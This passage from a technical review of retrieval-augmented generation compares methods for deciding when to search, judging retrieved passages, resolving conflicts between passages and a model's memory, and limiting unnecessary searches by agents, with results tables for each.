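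Adaptive-RAG's classifier picked the right label for 54.5% of questions, but for only 30.5% of those that needed no search. It sent nearly half of these to a single search and another fifth to repeated searches. Most of its mistakes on these questions therefore wasted time, though some also led to a wrong answer. One question was which corporate logo changed to a flat, sans-serif font in its first major change since 1999. Adaptive-RAG skipped the search, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered Google. The popularity rule retrieved text about Microsoft's logo, and GPT-3.5 answered Microsoft.

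Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Fast or Better?*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o. It scored 51.2% without searching, 55.3% with one search and 59.9% with repeated searches, which took 4.1 steps on average. Adaptive-RAG scored 59.1% with 2.0 steps. Su and colleagues' own method lets the operator choose how to balance accuracy against the number of steps. They trained one classifier to prefer the least searching that would suffice and another to choose only between one search and several, then averaged the two classifiers' weights in proportions the operator can adjust. The setting that searched least scored 52.0% with 0.2 steps per question, and the one that searched most scored 60.1% with 2.8.

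Self-RAG, by Asai and colleagues (2024), trains the reader itself to write special tokens that trigger a search, rate the passages it returns, and assess the answer, so it needs no separate classifier. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 34.1% with 0.74 searches per question. That is well below Adaptive-RAG's score, but Self-RAG was built on Llama 2 instead of the readers in the table, so the gap doesn't show that the tokens work worse than a classifier. The reader predicts the search token from its own weights, so a confident error can prevent a search here too.

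### Judging and repairing the passages

Once the search has finished, a system can check the passages. Corrective retrieval-augmented generation, or CRAG, by Yan and colleagues (2024), uses a small trained judge that gives each passage a relevance score between −1 and 1. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describes what happens next, with the thresholds for PopQA:

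1. If at least one passage scores above 0.59, the system keeps the retrieved text. It cuts the text into strips of three sentences, drops strips that score below −0.5, and gives the reader the best five.
2. If every passage scores below −0.99, the system discards them all and searches the web.
3. In all other cases, it combines the trimmed passages with web results.

Yalavarthi rebuilt CRAG with free components, using Phi-3-mini as the reader and Wikipedia's search in place of Google's. On 1,385 PopQA questions about obscure subjects, the rebuilt CRAG scored 54.4%, compared with 51.4% for a reader that always used the top passage. The original CRAG scored 54.9% with a different reader. The three-point gain is about 42 questions from a single run. There is no closed-book score for comparison.

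The judge was better at identifying which questions had useful passages than at improving the answers to the rest. The reader scored 78.1% on the 754 questions for which the judge approved a passage, 36.1% on the 252 for which it rejected every passage, and 19.3% on the 379 unclear cases. Retrieval had already gone well on the approved questions, so the 78.1% isn't a gain from CRAG. Adding Wikipedia search raised accuracy on the unclear cases to 23.0%. That should have added about one point to the overall score, but the published total for this version is lower, at 53.2%, so one of the figures may be wrong.

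Yalavarthi also measured how much each word contributed to the judge's score in nine examples. The judge scored passages mostly by matching names. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of Feilden's own article and lowered the score of a text about mitochondria. But for a question about who directed *Titanic*, the judge gave a low score to a passage with the correct answer, apparently because film titles were rare in its training. A judge of this kind would probably give a high score to the page about the wrong Michael Shelley, since the name matches. The judge also doesn't work as well on other subjects. On *ARC-Challenge*, a set of science questions, it put 88.3% of cases in the unclear group, and CRAG raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 85.2%.

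### Comparing the passages with the model's own answer

A judge that checks only relevance can't catch a passage that is relevant but false. Astute RAG, by Wang and colleagues (2025), tries to catch such passages by comparing sources. The reader first writes text about the question from what it learned in training. The system then labels this text and the retrieved passages by source and has the reader combine them into an answer. The method needs no training, but it runs the model extra times for each question.

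Astute RAG depends on the model's ability to tell which source is right. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ConFiQA, a question set with both true and falsified passages. With false passages, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters averaged 10.9% with ordinary prompting and 10.1% with Astute RAG, compared with 28.0% without passages. With true passages, Astute RAG raised the average from 68.8% to 69.7%. On medical exam questions with irrelevant passages, the model scored 62.2% with ordinary prompting and 56.7% with Astute RAG. A larger model might compare sources better, but a small one seems to gain little from having its own memory written out beside a convincing false passage.

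Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, give the reader three explicit signals instead. One trained encoder scores how closely the question and passage match in subject, another scores whether they are factually consistent, and the third signal estimates whether the reader can answer unaided. A small network turns these scores into vectors and places them at the start of the prompt. With this method, misleading passages overrode the reader's knowledge 29.3 points less often than with ordinary prompting, and good passages filled gaps in that knowledge 21.4 points more often. The method also beat Astute RAG by 3.6 points on Natural Questions with one Google result per question, and it adds only 0.3% to the reader's parameters. However, the third signal is still the model's estimate of its own knowledge, so the method remains weak when the model is confident but wrong.

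### Changing the weight of a passage during writing

Context-aware decoding, by Shi and colleagues (2024), changes how the reader picks each token. The system runs the reader twice, with and without the passage, and boosts the tokens that the passage made more likely. If $p_{\text{open}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{closed}}(y)$ are the two probabilities of a token $y$, the new probability is

$$p(y)\propto \frac{p_{\text{open}}(y)^{1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{closed}}(y)^{\alpha}}$$

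The system then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary open-book answering. Positive values increase the passage's influence, and negative values reduce it, down to $\alpha=-1$, which gives the closed-book answer.

In an invented example with two candidate answers, the reader without the passage gives its remembered answer 80% and the alternative 20%. The passage supports the alternative and raises it to 40%, leaving 60% for the remembered answer. With $\alpha=1$, the alternative scores $0.4^2/0.2=0.8$ and the remembered answer scores $0.6^2/0.8=0.45$. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these scores become 64% and 36%.

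| | Alternative, stated in the passage | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 20% | 80% |
| Ordinary open-book, $\alpha=0$ | 40% | 60% |
| Passage strengthened, $\alpha=1$ | 64% | 36% |
| Passage weakened, $\alpha=-0.5$ | 29% | 71% |

The formula multiplies whatever the passage adds to its answer's score by $1+\alpha$, regardless of whether the passage or the model's memory is right. If the passage names a company's new chief executive and the memory is out of date, this corrects an error that ordinary open-book answering would have left in place. The same calculation turns a right answer into a wrong one when the passage is false.

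Later versions vary the strength. *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AdaCAD sets it according to how much the two predictions conflict, and CoCoA sets it for each token, but neither takes into account which source is right. CK-PLUG shifts the balance only at tokens where a passage changes the reader's confidence. In the tests by Lin, Wen and colleagues, CK-PLUG averaged 70.0% with true passages, a point above ordinary prompting, but 9.2% with false ones, nearly two points below ordinary prompting.

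SPARK, by Li, Huang and colleagues, keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains a small gate for each feed-forward layer, a part of the network that helps store facts. The gate scales the layer's contribution up or down depending on the text so far. Training rewards answers that use the retrieved evidence faithfully. SPARK beat competing methods by up to 3.49% on standard question sets while adding about 0.01% to the number of parameters.

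### Training the reader to choose

The methods so far mostly leave the reader unchanged. Yoran and colleagues (2023) proposed training it on a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages, so that it learns to answer correctly with either. Amiraz and colleagues took this idea further by fine-tuning their readers on the most distracting passages, which helped. Such training shows the reader the right answer each time but doesn't compare the two sources.

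Knowledgeable-R1, the method that Lin, Wen and colleagues developed, makes that comparison. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. For each question, the reader writes some answers with the passages and some without. Each right answer earns a reward $R$ of 1, and each wrong one earns 0. The method then scores an answer by how far its reward is above or below the average of the whole group:

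$$A=\frac{R-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose the passages are false, all four answers written with them are wrong, and three of the four closed-book answers are right. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use only the answers written with passages, which all have the same reward and so provide no training signal. In the combined group of eight, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each right closed-book answer scores +1.29. Training then makes the reader more likely to give those answers even when the prompt contains the false passages.

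Closed-book answers usually do worse than open-book ones in training, because most passages help. The method multiplies the negative scores of closed-book answers by a factor between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts as training proceeds, to keep the reader from learning to ignore its memory. After training, the reader answers once, with the passages in its prompt, so each question takes no more compute than ordinary retrieval.

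Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, introduced a method called TRACE, which takes its lessons from a debate:

1. The reader answers a training question from the passages, a stronger model criticises the answer, and the reader revises it. A third model decides when to stop, after at most five rounds.
2. The system collects the right and wrong answers that came up, and notes whether the memory, the passages or both supported the right one. It leaves out questions that neither source could answer.
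3. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.
4. A further term penalises stopping too soon. Without it, the trained reader sometimes wrote "First" when the answer was "First Lady of the United States".

The debate takes place only during training. The table gives exact-match scores for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The first two columns are averages over ConFiQA's three question types, the third covers the medical exam, and the last uses HotpotQA with a mix of useful and distracting passages. The row for a perfect chooser is calculated from the published figures and shows what the untrained reader would score if a system always picked the better of its closed-book and open-book answers.

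| Method | True passages | False passages | Irrelevant passages | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 28.0 | 28.0 | 64.5 | 20.9 |
| Always retrieve | 68.8 | 10.9 | 62.2 | 20.4 |
| Perfect chooser between the two | 71.8 | 31.4 | 72.8 | 31.1 |
| Astute RAG | 69.7 | 10.1 | 56.7 | 17.9 |
| CK-PLUG | 70.0 | 9.2 | 55.0 | 22.7 |
| Fine-tuning on mixed true and false passages | 74.8 | 22.6 | 66.6 | 30.1 |
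| Reinforcement learning with passages only | 78.3 | 24.2 | 66.5 | 27.9 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2 | 36.9 | 67.6 | 31.5 |
| TRACE | 89.6 | 41.4 | 69.1 | 29.3 |

The methods that train the reader did far better with false passages than those that don't. When the passages were false, ordinary prompting lost 68% to 80% of the answers that Qwen had gotten right closed-book, depending on the type of question. Reinforcement learning with passages lost 38% to 54%, and Knowledgeable-R1 lost 10% to 34%. Knowledgeable-R1's headline improvement of 22.89% refers only to these questions.

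Lin, Wen and colleagues also say that the method causes no loss when passages are accurate. That is true compared with the untrained reader, but compared with reinforcement learning on passages only, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 2.5 and 1.9 points lower on the two multi-step types of question and 0.9 points higher on the single-step type. By the table's averages, it outscores passage-only training once more than about 8% of questions have false passages. In training, half of the questions had false passages, a far higher share than an ordinary search would produce. The researchers report that it still resisted false passages better when only 1% of the training passages were bad.

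Both trained readers beat the perfect chooser on ConFiQA, so better choosing can't fully explain their gains. Knowledgeable-R1 correctly answered 12% to 23% of the questions for which the untrained reader's memory and the passages were both wrong. Training must also have improved the reader's recall, its reasoning or the form of its answers. With irrelevant passages, where choosing well matters most, both trained readers scored below the perfect chooser.

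TRACE's lead over Knowledgeable-R1 has a similar explanation. Removing the term that discourages stopping early lowered TRACE's average on ConFiQA from 65.5% to 61.4%, while removing the debate lowered it only to 62.8%. An answer that stops at "First" gets no credit under exact match, so part of what TRACE learned was to finish its answers. The TRACE paper's scores for the other methods match those of Lin, Wen and colleagues to the last digit, which suggests that Huang and colleagues copied them instead of running the methods again.

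With Llama 3.1 as the reader, TRACE beat Knowledgeable-R1 on true passages but trailed it by 5.2 points on one of the three types of question with false passages. On HotpotQA, TRACE scored 31.2% and Knowledgeable-R1 scored 37.1%. Huang and colleagues say that TRACE works best when sources openly conflict, and less well when the reader has to piece together evidence from partly relevant text.

### Repeated search against ideal evidence

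When a model runs its own searches, it can look for better passages instead of only accepting or rejecting the first ones. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models and 1,186 chemistry questions that require one to four linked facts. The models answered closed-book, then with all the gold passages at once, and then by searching up to five times. After each search, the model wrote a partial answer and either searched again or stopped.

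The average score was 37.2% closed-book, 69.1% with the gold passages and 80.9% with repeated search. All 11 models did better with repeated search than with the gold passages, even though those passages contained every necessary fact and no irrelevant text. The gain ranged from 2.7 points for Mistral Large to 25.6 for GPT-4o.

Searching step by step also lets a model reason at greater length. GPT-4o wrote an average of 10 tokens per question when given the gold passages and 449 when it searched step by step. Astaraki and colleagues therefore gave three models the gold passages again and told them to reason before answering.

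| Reader | Gold passages | Gold passages, with reasoning first | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning version | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |

The instruction to reason accounts for about four fifths of the gain. Repeated search still leads by three to four points, which Astaraki and colleagues attribute to the model receiving the evidence in stages. The lead could also come from extra information, since each search returned ten passages and the gold set contained only the minimum.

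Repeated search also made the models get wrong, on average, 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly closed-book. The figure was 14.1% for Mistral Large, 11.7% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, 3.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because the models knew fewer than half the answers closed-book, always choosing the better of the closed-book and searched answers would add only about 1.4 points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 87.7% and 4.6 points to Mistral Large's 75.3%. A rule for choosing between the two answers could therefore improve these results much less than it could improve GPT-3's on PopQA.

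When the models gave wrong answers to questions they hadn't known, the correct answer was somewhere in the retrieved text 87.3% of the time. Models that stopped searching without enough evidence were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 74.2% when they stopped at a suitable point and 73.2% when they searched longer than necessary. Unneeded searches took more time and money but barely lowered accuracy on these questions.

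### Agents that search too much

Unneeded searches do more harm when a question has no answer. For the nine models in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, search added an average of 13.3 points on answerable questions but lowered the rate of correct refusals on unanswerable ones by 7.0 points. With equal numbers of each, the net gain is about three points.

The paper also measures the weighted tokens a model uses per correct response, counting a correct refusal as correct. The weighted total is the tokens the model writes, plus a quarter of the tokens it reads, plus 500 for each search. Search doubled the total per correct response, from 382 to 765. As the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini rose to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at a limit of about seven, while weighted tokens per correct response kept rising and correct refusals kept falling. A version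 of the model built for long research reports used about 38,900 weighted tokens per correct response.

One reason for this behaviour is that developers often train search agents by rewarding correct final answers, which gives an agent no reason to avoid a search that doesn't make the answer worse. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, followed an agent trained this way and found that by training step 50 it almost never answered without searching. Eventually, about half its searches came after it already had enough evidence.

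When each search carried a fixed penalty, the agent learned to avoid necessary searches too, and its accuracy collapsed around training step 250. The right amount of searching also changed as the agent improved. The agent could answer 12.7% of the questions without searching at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300.

Throughout training, SAAS therefore tests what the agent knows. For each question, the agent makes several attempts with search turned off and several with it on. If enough attempts without search succeed, every search on that question reduces the reward. If only attempts with search succeed, the penalty applies just to searches beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer. An attempt that ends in a wrong answer gets no penalty, so the agent can't gain by guessing quickly. The penalties begin only after accuracy has stopped improving.

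The table gives averages over seven question sets for agents built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Search-R1 and HiPRAG are earlier training methods, and HiPRAG also penalises unnecessary searches.

| Agent | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.1 | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 42.9 | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 49.8 | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 48.7 | 0.97 |

On average, SAAS used fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG and scored about one point lower, but the results differed widely between question sets. On TriviaQA, where the model could already answer many questions without searching, both scored 74.0%, but SAAS searched 0.56 times per question and HiPRAG 2.04 times. On Natural Questions, SAAS searched 0.74 times per question and scored 47.8%, while HiPRAG searched 1.96 times and scored 56.0%.
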